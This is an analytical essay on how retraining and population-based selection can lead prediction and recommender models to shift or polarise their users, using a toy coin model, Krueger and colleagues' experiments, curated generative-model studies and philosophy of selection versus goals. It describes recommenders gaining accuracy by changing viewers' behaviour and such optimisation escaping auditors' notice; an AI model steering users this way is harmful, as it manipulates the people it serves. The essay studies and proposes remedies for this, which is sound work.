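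In three of five runs, the agent continued to cooperate 80 to 90 per cent of the time, with both averages close to −0.07. The reward table suggests why the averages stayed close together. When the average for defecting rises above the average for cooperating, the agent starts to defect repeatedly, and every defection after the first earns −1/2, which pulls the average for defecting back down. These five runs belong to a full set of 30, of which ten failed. Some runs still failed when Krueger and colleagues extended them from 3,000 to 50,000 steps.

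The result depends on an unusual initial setup. Krueger and colleagues gave the agent one invented memory of defecting after a defection and set its first state to cooperation. Without a setup of this kind, the agent always learned to defect. The Q-learning runs therefore show that a zero discount does not guarantee myopic behaviour, but they don't show that ordinary Q-learning often produces non-myopic behaviour.

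### A simulated news recommender

To see whether selection has similar effects in a less artificial task, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on something. The more users of that type like the top article, the more often they return. Their interest in that type of article also grows a little each time they see it. The recommender can therefore change both who visits the site and what visitors like.

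The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict clicks. Twenty copies learned in parallel, each with its own population of users, and every ten steps the outer loop replaced the least accurate with copies of the most accurate. Over 20 trials, accuracy rose faster with this loop than without it. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests moved further from where they started. Some shift happened with and without the loop, because it is built into the simulation. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up almost the whole audience.

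Faster learning could cause faster change by itself, since a more accurate recommender is better at finding articles that people like, and those articles bring them back. Comparing learners at equal accuracy helps to separate this effect from selection. Learners under population-based training caused less shift than plain learners at low accuracy, and more only above 60 per cent accuracy. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners pick up the incentive. The figures fit that reading, but they are averages over trials, learners and time steps, so they don't establish that the loop copied particular learners because those learners had shifted their users. The overall pattern also depended on the user types being about equally common at the start and on the mix of users changing faster than their interests.

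### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which leaves the loss and the outer loop unchanged. N learners rotate through N copies of the environment, moving to a new copy after every step. If N is larger than the number of steps between the outer loop's comparisons, no learner spends more than one step in any copy before its results are compared. A learner that cooperates improves the environment for the next learner to arrive, which is one of its competitors, so cooperation no longer improves its own rank.

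In the coin example, context swapping would make separate scoring close to pooled scoring. Suppose viewers responded to a model's rankings only a month later, and the platform moved every model to a different group each month. Each model would then face viewers whom another model had influenced, and selection would settle at 0.143 on average.

Swapping brought undesired behaviour close to the level of plain learners in both unit tests. The main exception was a population of ten agents with an interval of one round, which still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. No Q-learning run with swapping cooperated most of the time.

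Swapping failed in the news recommender. With population-based training, it made no significant difference to the rate or size of the shift, and without it, the main effect of swapping was to slow learning. Krueger and colleagues had expected swapping to be unsuitable there because each learner's users develop in their own direction, so the best recommendations for one population may be wrong for the next. A real platform would have the same difficulty if it swapped models between countries or age groups. Swapping also requires that the copies do not influence one another, and viewers who share clips across groups would break that condition.

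### When users choose the outputs

Selection can also act on what a model produces. The image generator Midjourney typically returns four pictures for a request, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like. A public dataset called JourneyDB contains only the enlarged pictures, and developers can train later models on it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses this kind of retraining, in which a model learns from the outputs of earlier models that people chose to keep.

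In their setup, a user sees K outputs and picks one with probability proportional to eʳ, where r is a reward that measures how much people like that output. The next model is the best fit to the chosen outputs. The fitting step has no access to r or to the rejected outputs, and its loss measures only how well the new model reproduces the chosen outputs.

If pictures of type A have a reward of 1 and pictures of type B have a reward of 0, users shown one of each pick A about 73 per cent of the time. If the first model produces equal numbers of both and users always choose between two pictures, the share of A in the next five models is 62, 72, 82, 89 and 93 per cent. By the fifth, A's share is well above the 73 per cent rate at which users pick it over B, and it keeps rising towards 100 per cent.

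Ferbach and colleagues prove a general version of this. Each round raises the average of eʳ by at least

((K − 1)/K) × (variance of eʳ)/(highest possible eʳ).

The reward keeps growing as long as the outputs differ in reward, so the process can stop only when all outputs have the same reward. If the first model gave some probability to outputs with the highest reward, later models converge to the first model restricted to those outputs. Curation cannot create a kind of output that the first model never produced.

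They also connect the process to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models. Developers fit a reward to people's choices, then train the model to score highly on it, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. When K is very large, t rounds of curated retraining produce the same distribution as this method with a penalty weight of 1/t. A procedure whose loss doesn't include the reward can therefore produce the same model as one that explicitly maximises it.

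The proof assumes that the reward stays fixed and has an upper limit, that each new model matches the chosen outputs exactly, and that training uses only those outputs. The users' choices shift the model but the users do not change, unlike in the coin example, where the model's predictions shift people's behaviour.

In their main experiment, Ferbach and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round the model generated 50,000 images, and an image classifier, acting as a simulated user, kept 2,500 of them, favouring those it identified as aeroplanes. Over ten rounds the model came to produce almost nothing but aeroplanes. In a second run, the classifier favoured any image it could classify with confidence, whatever the class. Because it was more confident about some classes than others, the classes' shares of the output still became increasingly unequal.

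Later experiments reproduce the drift. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) also reports a growing share of aeroplanes under honest curation. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) reused the CIFAR-10 set-up in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*. They measured the variety of classes by entropy, which is 0 if every image belongs to one class and about 2.3 if all ten are equally common. With a single preference, entropy fell to 0.03. These runs show that the effect occurs even with finite samples and imperfect training. They provide no evidence about how real people choose, because all of them used a classifier in place of the user.

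### Mixed and changing preferences

Much of the work since 2024 relaxes the assumption of a single fixed preference. Falahati and colleagues use one reward for a share q of the choices and a second reward for the rest. They prove that if the two rewards favour sufficiently different outputs, and neither has too small a share, the model does not collapse onto the outputs favoured by one reward. As the favoured outputs become more distinct, their proportions approach q and 1 − q. In an idealised case, this mixture is also the weighted Nash bargaining solution, meaning that it maximises a weighted product of the two groups' gains, although no step in the retraining computes that product.

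Their image experiments show how easily a minority preference can disappear. The entropy was 1.10 with two equally weighted preferences, 0.79 with a 40:60 split, and 0.04 with a 30:70 split, which is about the same as with a single preference. The theory allows for this, because the minority's reward may also give some weight to outputs the majority favours. Some of the minority's choices then reinforce those outputs, and a small group cannot make up the loss. In another simulation, two preferences that were too close together led to a single compromise. *The Alignment Game* (2025), which studies curation by a model's owner and the public together, likewise finds that combining preferences can reduce diversity, and that small differences in preference can change the long-run result.

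Users' preferences may also change in response to the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) represents users' taste by a vector that moves a fraction β of the way towards the model's average output after each round. If the model trains only on curated outputs, any kind of output can become the final one, and a kind takes over if it has a large enough early advantage in both supply and taste. The final model matches users' final preferences, but those preferences formed around what the model was already producing. A high reward at the end is therefore poor evidence that the process served the preferences people had at the start.

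In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the model produced over 95 per cent aeroplanes after 20 rounds when users initially preferred aeroplanes, and mostly cats when users initially preferred cats. This is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems, because two different fixed preferences would also have produced two different models, and with β at 0.01, users' taste could move at most 18 per cent of the way towards the model's output in 20 rounds. However, they report that lock-in persisted when they varied β.

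Adding real data changes the result. Ferbach and colleagues found that the classes stayed roughly balanced when a third of the training data was curated output and the rest was real. The average reward still rose before levelling off. Wei and colleagues prove that with enough real data, the model and the users' taste converge to the same end state from any starting point. When 90 per cent of their training data was real, the classes stayed close to equal whichever class users preferred at first.

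With the sharpness of choice used in the experiment, the proof applies only if less than one in ten billion training examples is a curated output, whereas the experiment used one in ten. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the constants in this condition describe a worst case. They also give a method for choosing the real data so that selected classes keep a minimum share. When the minimum was 8 per cent for frogs, horses, ships and trucks, all four were still above it after 20 rounds, even though 67 per cent of the training data was curated output. In this case the platform does have a target for the outcome, and pursues it by choosing the training data.

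Real data gives less protection against people who curate in bad faith. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* finds that a limited amount of real data does not stop them from pulling the model away from what users want. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) proves that when disagreement is only noise, retraining with real data converges and is robust to bounded errors in the reward. It leaves open what happens if the pattern of noise changes over time.

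If models train on one another's outputs, more curation can leave a model less aligned with its own users' preferences. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) proves this for two models, each of which may learn from the other's outputs. More curation for the first model changes its outputs, and so changes the second model's training data. The second model's altered outputs then enter the first model's training data, and this effect can outweigh the direct benefit of curation. For a model trained only on its own curated outputs, more curation always helped.

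None of this work tests whether curation favours outputs that are especially good at changing people's tastes. Ferbach and colleagues hold tastes fixed. In Wei and colleagues' model, every output shifts people's tastes towards its own features at the same rate, so there are no differences in persuasiveness for curation to select.

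## Is selection a way of pursuing a goal?

Selection on separate audiences moves the coin model's parameter from 0.143 to about 0.25, and viewers' behaviour changes with it. Someone who saw only the result might think the platform had been trying to make its viewers predictable. Biologists and philosophers have long argued about whether natural selection should be described as "trying" to do anything, and writers on AI have argued similarly about what counts as optimisation.

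### Annealing and the heat-seeking missile

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) argues that people use "optimisation" for two clusters of processes that they ought to distinguish. His example of selection is simulated annealing, a search algorithm. It constructs a candidate, such as a set of weights for a neural network, gets a direct score for how good it is, and tries again. It can construct any candidate in the space it searches. The score does not depend on earlier attempts, and only the final candidate matters.

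His example of control is a heat-seeking missile. Its sensors and steering respond to the target throughout the flight, but it flies only once. Each adjustment affects both how well the flight goes and which adjustments remain possible. Full feedback is available only for the path the missile takes, and it comes too late to use.

The difference affects how an observer can measure the strength of a process. The usual measure, which Demski takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is how small a target the process hits within a space of possibilities. For annealing, the space and the score are explicit, so an observer can compare the algorithm's output with a candidate picked at random. For a missile, the observer has to imagine the flights that didn't happen and decide what an unguided one would have looked like. The observer may also have to infer the goal, because a controller need not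 contain an explicit one.

Demski then orders five things by how much they resemble agents. A bottlecap keeps water in a bottle but has no meaningful sensors or actuators. A thermostat corrects the temperature when a reading is off. Real thermostats store the target temperature, but one can imagine versions in which no single part does. A plant resembles a very complex thermostat with no visible target, yet it achieves complicated things in complicated surroundings. A guided missile may use a simple model of the world to track its target, though Demski guesses that it relies on formulae rather than search. A chess program has to play one game well, which is a control problem, and it does so by searching through many possible moves.

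Demski was responding to an essay that reserved the word "optimiser" for systems that search internally for options that score well on an explicit objective. Of the five examples, only the chess program clearly meets that definition. Demski thinks things become agent-like somewhere before that point. The coin model by itself would fall at the bottlecap end, because its fixed θ of 0.25 affects what viewers do but nothing in the model responds to their actions.

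### Four criteria and their exceptions

Demski has no formal definition of either cluster. He tries several criteria and finds a problem with each.

Selection and control often differ in the quality of their feedback, but that difference does not define them. A classic search gets a perfect evaluation of any candidate, while a controller learns the full result too late to act on it. Yet stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, works from noisy feedback, and Demski still counts it as selection. Likewise, a thermostat would still be a controller if its thermometer were perfect.

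Selection and control also usually differ in whether a choice changes the options available later. A search can return to any candidate and find it as good as before, whereas a chess player cannot take back a move. The multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown odds, is an exception. The machines never change, so no choice affects the later options, but Demski regards it as a control problem because the gambler keeps the winnings and losses from every pull.

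That suggests a division between offline processes, where only the end result counts and so millions of poor intermediate attempts do no harm, and online processes, where every step has real consequences. Demski calls this the best definition so far, but gives natural selection as a counterexample because he considers it obviously selection, although it looks much more like an online process.

"Selection" describes what happens inside a process, where there are options, trials and evaluations, while "control" describes how effective something is from the outside, whatever is going on within it. An observer can look at any process in either way, for example by asking how a search algorithm's single output performs in the world, or by looking for beliefs and plans inside a controller. On this view, the two terms name kinds of analysis, not kinds of object, and a chess program should be analysed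 in both ways. Demski ends by saying that he is probably still somewhat confused about the issue. A reader's comment on the post raises another doubt: a machine built on one strategy can often emulate a machine built on another, so knowing a machine's internal structure may not help much in predicting its behaviour.

### Retraining by these criteria

Applied to the coin, the criteria give different answers for different parts of the retraining process.

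| Criterion | Inner step | Plain retraining over many months | Selection on separate audiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | The same records score every candidate | Viewers respond only to the deployed model | Viewers respond to each of a few candidates, with noise |
| Do choices change later ones? | No | Yes, through the records | Not for the coin, but yes for viewers who remember |
| Offline or online | Offline, since only the final fit goes into use | Online, since every model affects real viewers | Online |
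| Internal description | A search for the best fit | A chain of separate searches | A comparison of deployed models |

The inner step of retraining meets every criterion for selection. The sequence of deployed models, like a missile, follows one path through a world that it changes. Demski notes that the best-known way to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it, and retraining might appear to have that structure.

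A chess program, however, searches a model of the game that includes the effects of its own moves. Demski compares such a search to a map and the real game to the territory. In retraining, the records serve as the map, and the inner step treats them as fixed. They don't include the effect of the next deployment, so the search cannot take it into account.

Plain retraining also lacks the kind of correction that makes a thermostat a controller. Suppose viewers' tastes change and μ, the link between feature and outcome that exists regardless of the prediction, rises from 0.1 to 0.15. The deployed model has θ = 0.143, and the actual link m rises from 0.143 to 0.193. A controller that held viewers' behaviour steady would push m back down. Retraining instead raises θ to 0.193, which pushes m up to 0.208, and both settle at 0.214. Each retraining also shrinks the gap between m and θ, from 0.05 to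 0.015 and then to 0.0045.

If this loop regulates anything, it regulates the error of its predictions. It does so by moving the prediction towards the outcome, and the outcome moves as a side effect. A comparable thermostat would turn its own dial to match the room's temperature, and its heater would run harder as the dial rose.

### A search that changes its own scores

Demski sets aside searches whose objective depends on the choices made while searching, because they do not seem interesting for his purposes. Performative retraining is such a case. For example, the candidate θ = 0.143 has a loss of 0.242 on records collected under a model with θ = 0, 0.230 on records collected under itself, and 0.220 on records collected under a model with θ = 0.25. The same candidate's score therefore depends on the platform's previous choice.

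This is how plain retraining can start at the performative optimum and end with a higher loss, although it always picks the best candidate. On the records from the model with θ = 0.25, the best fit is θ = 0.175, with a loss of 0.219. After the platform deploys this model and viewers respond, its loss is 0.227, compared with 0.225 for the model it replaced.

This undermines the usual way of measuring selection, because there is no fixed score on which to compare the loop's output with a random candidate. Retraining does take every starting value to the same small target, 0.143. But this value has the lowest loss only on the records it produces itself, so reaching it does not show that retraining was improving any score that existed beforehand.

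If viewers have no memory, selection on separate audiences gives each model a fixed score again, because its expected loss is the same every month, whatever the platform deployed before. The outer loop is then an ordinary search that evaluates its candidates on people. It fits Demski's description of selection better than the full cycle of plain retraining does, and it now scores models partly on their influence on viewers.

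Yudkowsky's entry *Optimization* (2026) defines optimisation as a viewpoint on a process, useful when we can easily predict properties of the outcome by supposing that something forced them towards a target. Selection on separate audiences meets this condition. Anyone who knows that it favours low loss can predict θ = 0.25 when ε is 0.3, and θ = 0.0625 when ε is −0.3, without following the monthly tests. But Yudkowsky also describes an optimisation process as searching for actions and plans *predicted* to reach otherwise improbable states. The platform's monthly comparison uses observed results, without predicting what a change in θ will do to viewers.

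### Selected behaviour and predicted behaviour

*Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* (Douglas, 2026) builds on this difference by distinguishing two explanations for why something reliably achieves an outcome. Its behaviour may have been guided by predictions about how to achieve the outcome, made either by the thing itself or by its designer. Or a selective process may have kept the behaviour because it achieved the outcome. A hacker finds a way into a secure system by prediction, while bacteria develop resistance to antibiotics by selection. Many cases are mixed, such as dog breeding, and Douglas holds that every predictive optimiser emerged from selection.

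Calling a watch-time model "predictive" can mislead, because the model predicts what viewers will do but not how deploying it will affect them. In Douglas's sense, then, a model can consist only of predictions and still affect viewers entirely through selection.

Douglas warns of three mistakes people make when they treat a selected system as a predictive one. One is to assume that the system intends its results. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) gives the example of the *Portia* spider, which takes long detours around obstacles to reach its prey, even losing sight of it on the way. Experiments found that the spider follows a simple rule about whether there are horizontal lines in its field of vision, although it looks as if it has planned the route.

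Another mistake is to expect selected behaviour to generalise. Evolution shaped human appetites that once promoted reproduction, and people now use contraceptives and eat too much ice cream. The coin model has the same weakness. Suppose selection has taken θ to 0.25 and the platform then stops using predictions to arrange the screen, so that ε falls to zero. The model's loss rises to 0.2625, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by predicting 1/2 for every clip. A system that had worked out why exaggeration had reduced its loss would switch to θ = 0.1 as soon as it learned of the new display rule, but the selected model contains no information about the reason.

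The outer loop can still recover if it keeps running. With monthly steps of 0.01, it needs about 15 months to bring θ back to 0.1, whereas a refit would do so in one round. Poor generalisation is therefore a property of the selected model more than of the process that selected it, and it makes the shift look less like the work of something that understood its aim.

People may also underestimate how much optimisation has gone into a selected system, because the computation leaves so little evidence. If each monthly comparison uses 240,000 viewings per group, eleven months of tests on three groups use about eight million viewings. The tests produce only one number, which an auditor could easily mistake for a slightly careless estimate.

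### Does gradient descent select anything?

Douglas lists gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that reduces the loss, among the selective processes. A commenter on the post objects that gradient descent has no pool of candidates, no acceptance or rejection, and no competition. In other selective processes, culling a varied population leaves more of some quality in the survivors. The commenter adds that training a language model with evolutionary strategies, which do use variation, reportedly leads to different behaviour from training it with gradient descent.

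One commenter replies that gradient descent and natural selection are the same "with a squint", since both work locally, with little or no foresight, in a space with very many dimensions. In this comparison, gradient descent selects among all the small steps it could take according to the slope of the loss. The commenter accepts that real versions differ in how they propose changes and decide which to keep. Another commenter points out that natural selection has no mechanism of its own for maintaining variation, so the lack of a step that proposes candidates does not set gradient descent apart. A third suggestion is that gradient descent selects among circuits already present in the random starting weights, but a respondent said this was simply false as far as they knew.

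The replies are partly right, as the coin example shows. Suppose the platform tries θ + d and θ − d on the same records and keeps the one with the lower loss. For a small d, the difference between their losses is about 2d times the slope of the loss at θ. The trial therefore favours the downhill direction, which gradient descent finds by calculating the slope.

But the loss has two slopes, depending on whether the records are fixed or viewers respond to each candidate separately. With the records fixed, the loss is 1/4 − 2mθ + θ² and its slope is 2(θ − m). At the stable point, θ = m ≈ 0.143, this slope is zero and gradient descent stops. If viewers respond to each candidate separately, the loss is 1/4 − 0.2θ + 0.4θ², and its slope at the same point is about −0.086, so selection keeps increasing θ and lowering the loss. A trial of rival candidates on fixed records would also stop at 0.143,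 while a gradient method that estimated the second slope would continue to 0.25.

The objection to the word "selective" is fair. But the influence on viewers counts as goal-directed steering when each candidate's score includes that candidate's effect on its own data, not because the candidates compete.

### Natural selection and its products

Evolution is the standard case of a process that produces apparent design without a designer. Veit (2021) observes in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* that in popular accounts "mother nature" chooses the best traits and discards the worst. Okasha, a philosopher of biology, rejects this as a literal description. He writes that Darwinism rules out the idea that evolution is in any sense goal-directed, but leaves open whether its products are. A salmon returning to the stream where it hatched may have a goal even though the process that shaped salmon has none.

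Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) distinguishes two ways of thinking about agents. According to Wilson's review, "type 1" treats an evolved thing, usually an organism, as an agent with interests and strategies, while "type 2" treats natural selection itself as the agent. Okasha considers the first well grounded and argues that the second often overreaches and causes confusion.

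If selection were an agent, its obvious goal would be to maximise fitness. Okasha reviews the main attempts to prove mathematically that selection does this and concludes that each depends on assumptions that do not always hold. Whether organisms are well adapted is therefore an empirical question.

In the coin example, selection on pooled records fails in this way, because it can raise the loss of the models in use from 0.225 to 0.230. Someone who described this loop as an agent trying to reduce loss would wrongly expect the loss to fall.

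Talk of what "the loop wants" is type 2 thinking because it treats the process as an agent, whereas talk of what a particular model wants would be type 1. According to Wilson, Okasha justifies type 1 thinking about organisms by their goal-directed behaviour, flexible responses to the environment, and adaptations. These reasons do not easily apply to the coin model, which lacks the first two. Genes lack them too, but Okasha still allows some agential thinking about genes based on adaptations alone.

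### Functions without goals

Okasha's definition requires an adaptation to "confer a fitness advantage and have evolved for that reason". The selected-effect theory, the standard theory of biological function, similarly defines a trait's function as the effect for which selection favoured it, so a trait can have a function that nobody intended.

Philosophers of biology, following Elliott Sober, also distinguish selection *of* a thing from selection *for* a property. There is selection of whatever survives and of all its properties, but there is selection for a property only if that property helped cause the survival.

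In plain retraining, the inner step picks a model because it matches the records, not because of its influence on viewers. When models are run on separate audiences, the platform keeps a model with an exaggerated θ partly because its effect on viewers lowered its loss, so the model is selected partly for that effect. Pooling the records checks this by removing only that advantage, and the exaggeration then disappears.

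On the selected-effect theory, the exaggeration has a function when the platform scores models separately, but it is less clear what that function is. The exaggeration moves viewers' responses to the two kinds of clip further apart. This makes the responses easier to predict, which lowers the loss and so keeps the model in use. Okasha points out that singling out one of these effects as "the" function is partly a matter of convention. One engineer could say that the exaggeration is for accuracy and another that it is for polarising viewers, and the theory would not settle which is right. It does establish that the change in viewers is one of the reasons the model is in use.

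A function is still not a goal. Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, in which freshwater plankton rise and sink over the day. Wright took the goal of this behaviour to be keeping the light around them roughly constant, and its function to be keeping their oxygen supply constant. Okasha says the benefit is more likely to be something like avoiding predators, but he accepts that a behaviour's function can be something that merely accompanies its goal. Some things have only a function. It makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, or what a parameter of 0.25 is for, but not what goal either has.

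### When "the loop wants" is useful

Okasha sees a point in saying that a swallow wants to escape the cold, even when the biologist means only that migration evolved because it helped swallows survive. Unlike a function, which belongs to a single trait, a want belongs to the whole organism, so saying that an organism wants something implies that its traits evolved to contribute to one overall goal. Okasha calls this unity of purpose.

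He gives cases where the unity partly breaks down. Some male fruit flies carry an X chromosome with genes that disable all sperm bearing a Y chromosome, which benefits the X chromosome but leaves the fly with fewer viable sperm. A liver fluke makes an infected ant climb to the tip of a blade of grass every evening, where a sheep may eat them both. A biologist who treats the fly or the ant as a fully unified agent will not understand what it does.

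A retraining loop can lack unity in much the same way. Suppose that every month the platform refits the coin model to its latest records, tests the refitted model and two versions with θ 0.01 higher and 0.01 lower on separate audiences, and deploys the winner. The refit pulls θ towards 0.143, and the comparison pulls it towards 0.25. The loop settles at 0.157, where the refit lowers θ by 0.01 each month and the comparison raises it by the same amount. That value neither fits the records best nor gives the lowest loss after deployment, and no single goal explains it, although each step has its own explanation.

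Wilson doubts that the condition matters so much. Human agents are often disunified, and we still ordinarily talk about them as agents. Okasha says that a plant with male sterility does not have sterility as a goal, because mitochondrial genes cause it for their own benefit. Wilson replies that one could just as well say that the plant "tolerates" these genes. One could likewise say that the loop tolerates its refits. But if such language can fit any result, we can no longer predict anything about θ from the claim that the loop wants something.

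In *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, the evolutionary biologist Gardner (2019) argues that treating organisms as agents is justified solely by whether it leads to hypotheses that survive testing. Gardner thinks Okasha worries too much about whether organisms really fit the description. Biologists studying rabbits find it useful to treat population size as a complex number, and nobody objects that a population can't contain a complex number of rabbits. Biologists who treat organisms as agents don't have to believe that a trait has reached its optimum, but they do have to specify who the agent is and what its goal is. Gardner wants evolutionary theory to supply the answer.

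By this standard, "the loop wants a low loss after deployment" is a hypothesis, and it predicts θ = 0.25. Selection on separate audiences does end there, but plain retraining and selection on pooled records both end at 0.143, and the result is 0.182 when half the feedback on each group comes from its own model. For pooled records, a better hypothesis is that each model wants to fit the shared records. Models scored on shared records are competing within their group, and Gardner's theory has a close parallel, in which a social group can count as an agent with the goal of maximising its fitness only if selection within the group is absent or negligible, as in a group of clones.

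Gardner's approach therefore permits "the loop wants" in a narrow set of cases, as shorthand for a calculation. It also permits more than one choice of agent. He notes that a white blood cell engulfing a bacterium can count as an agent or as part of the body's response, because both descriptions yield the same predictions. With separate audiences, "each model wants a low loss" and "the loop wants a low loss" both predict 0.25, so prediction alone cannot show whether to attribute the shift to the individual models or to the loop.

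Okasha concludes that goal-directedness is an objective property only if the processes that have it share some internal mechanism. Without a shared mechanism, people may be grouping processes that merely strike them as purposeful. He thinks the most promising candidate is an inner representation of the goal that helps produce the behaviour. The outer loop stores a score for each model, but it has no representation of the state it brings about, which is viewers who are easier to predict.

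### Where the comparison with evolution fails

The comparison fits plain retraining least well. Only one model is in use at a time, and each new model replaces the last whether or not the last one did well. No deployed model outcompetes another, so under the selected-effect theory, a model's effects on viewers have no function.

Inheritance also works differently. Pope notes in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that evolution passes information to the next generation only by changing the genome, because death erases what each animal has learned. A platform passes on the records and often the learned parameters. Changes can therefore accumulate from one model to the next without differential survival, as when plain retraining moves θ from 0.1 to 0.143. Someone who reasons from evolution may credit selection with a shift that came from inheritance alone.

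Engineers can choose which variants selection acts on, which nobody does in evolution. Novick, in *One Kind of Adaptationism*, argues that selection can explain why a trait beat the variants that were available, but not why it evolved instead of variants that never appeared. On the coin platform, somebody decided to test only changes of 0.01 in θ. If the platform had tested only smaller values of θ, selection would have left the parameter at 0.143. Retraining on curated pictures is also limited by which variants are available.

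An engineer decides what the outer loop scores, whereas nobody decides what counts as fitness in the wild. In this respect the process resembles dog breeding, which Douglas places between selection and prediction. A comment on Douglas's post gives the similar example of an art contest. An art lover predicts that a contest will turn up good art, the contest selects it, and the artists predict what will win. Likewise, an engineer who sets up an outer loop has predicted that comparing deployed models will improve accuracy, so the arrangement as a whole does have an aim, which is accuracy. But the engineer may never have considered that some of the improvement would come from changing the viewers.

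When recommenders stay in use only because they happen to keep their viewers, and nobody compares them, the process is closer to natural selection than any loop that scores its candidates. But Demski notes that a filter, which accepts or rejects each candidate once, has limited power to optimise, and that natural selection is much more powerful because it repeats. A company that lets its weaker recommenders fall out of use has filtered them once, without refining how the survivors keep viewers. If its engineers then build each new recommender by copying a survivor and altering it slightly, the filtering repeats. After enough rounds, the features that keep viewers would have a function according to the selected-effect theory, even if nobody had ever computed a score.

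## Which tests for goal-directedness does a retraining loop pass?

An outer loop that scores models on separate audiences keeps the biased coin near θ = 0.25 partly because of that value's effect on viewers. This gives the exaggeration a function, which is not the same as a goal. Computer scientists have proposed formal tests for whether a system pursues a goal, based on how it adapts, what it gains from its influence, how it recovers from disturbances and how well a goal predicts its behaviour. None of these proposals covers the coin, so the results below are calculated from its formulas, with μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3 unless stated otherwise.

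### Rocks, mice and thermostats

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit counts as an agent because it would choose another price if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly blocks the water very well, but it is not an agent because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

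Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose only 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, so the mouse's best choice is right. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left and gives the mouse time to learn this, it should start choosing left. It should also switch if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it did not choose.

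To make this precise, Kenton and colleagues use two layers of variables. The ordinary variables record what happens in a single run, such as the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable that describes the rule generating it. The mouse's decision rule generates its choice, the chance of slipping affects its position, and the distribution of the cheese affects whether it gets the cheese. An experimenter changes a mechanism for every run, waits for the mouse to adapt, and then records its new decision rule.

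The mouse's decision rule responds to changes in both the ice and the cheese, but the mouse values only the cheese for its own sake. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the rule would stop responding to the ice. Kenton and colleagues call a link from one mechanism to another terminal if the second mechanism still responds to the first when the variable being changed no longer affects anything else, but stops responding when the decision no longer affects anything. If a link is terminal, the variable whose mechanism it points to is a decision, and that decision optimises the variable whose mechanism the link comes from.

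Whether a system counts as an agent often depends on whether it includes the process that made it. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat won't change its behavior, so by this definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning in the same way. A trained policy with frozen parameters is generally not an agent, but the training process is, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

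A frozen coin model fails this test as well. If the platform stops using predictions to arrange the screen, ε falls to zero and the frozen model's θ does not change. Plain retraining passes, since θ moves from 0.143 to 0.1. If the platform instead changes the screen so that a prediction makes the predicted outcome less likely, with ε = −0.3, θ moves to 0.077. Selection on separate audiences also passes, with θ moving from 0.25 to 0.1 under the first change and to 0.0625 under the second.

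The terminal links show what each procedure optimises. Both procedures respond to a change in the loss, and would stop responding if predictions affected neither the viewers nor the loss, so the prediction is a decision and accuracy is its objective. Neither procedure has viewers' behaviour as an objective in its own right, because neither would respond to it if the loss did not depend on it.

On this analysis, plain retraining and selection have the same causal diagram. The prediction affects viewers, viewers affect the loss, and the procedure adjusts the prediction to reduce the loss. The shared diagram does not establish that both use viewers as a means to accuracy, because Kenton and colleagues prove that their method finds the right diagram only under several assumptions. One is that every agent makes the best response to its situation. Plain retraining does not do this when its influence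 on viewers is counted, because it settles at a higher loss than the lowest it could reach. It makes a best response only in the narrower sense of fitting records that it takes as given.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their method. In one of their examples, one agent's choice affects only a second agent's payoff, and the second agent's choice affects the first's payoff. The first agent could benefit by adopting a rule that changes how the second behaves, but the paper's assumptions exclude this, so the method wrongly classifies the first agent's choice as a chance event. They leave open which learners would discover such an indirect route. In a retraining loop, the inner step has no direct route by which its influence could be rewarded, but the outer loop creates one by comparing models after viewers have responded.

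### Influence that pays

A test for goal-directed influence must therefore distinguish a system that merely responds to its own effects from one that responds because those effects improve its score. Part of this distinction comes from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), which studies what a system has an incentive to do, given its objective and the causal structure around it. One of its examples, similar to Krueger and colleagues' recommender, is an algorithm that recommends posts to get clicks and might use polarising ones to make the user's clicks more predictable.

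Everitt and colleagues say that a system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can influence its score through that variable. To check this, we can imagine that a user receives the usual post but holds the opinions that a different post would have produced. If the number of clicks changes, part of the post's effect on clicks runs through the user's opinions. An earlier concept, the intervention incentive, applied whenever a system would benefit from being able to set a variable to any value. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticises this concept for including events that the system could not bring about. For example, the coin's loss would be lower if every viewer finished every clip with X = +1, but no permitted prediction can raise the chance above 0.75.

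The same thought experiment works for the coin. If the predictions stay those of the model with θ = 0.143 but viewers behave as they would under θ = 0.25, the loss falls from 0.230 to 0.220, so there is a control incentive on viewers' behaviour. This incentive exists for the frozen model, plain retraining and the outer loop, since all three have the same viewers and the same loss. It would not exist for any of them if ε were zero.

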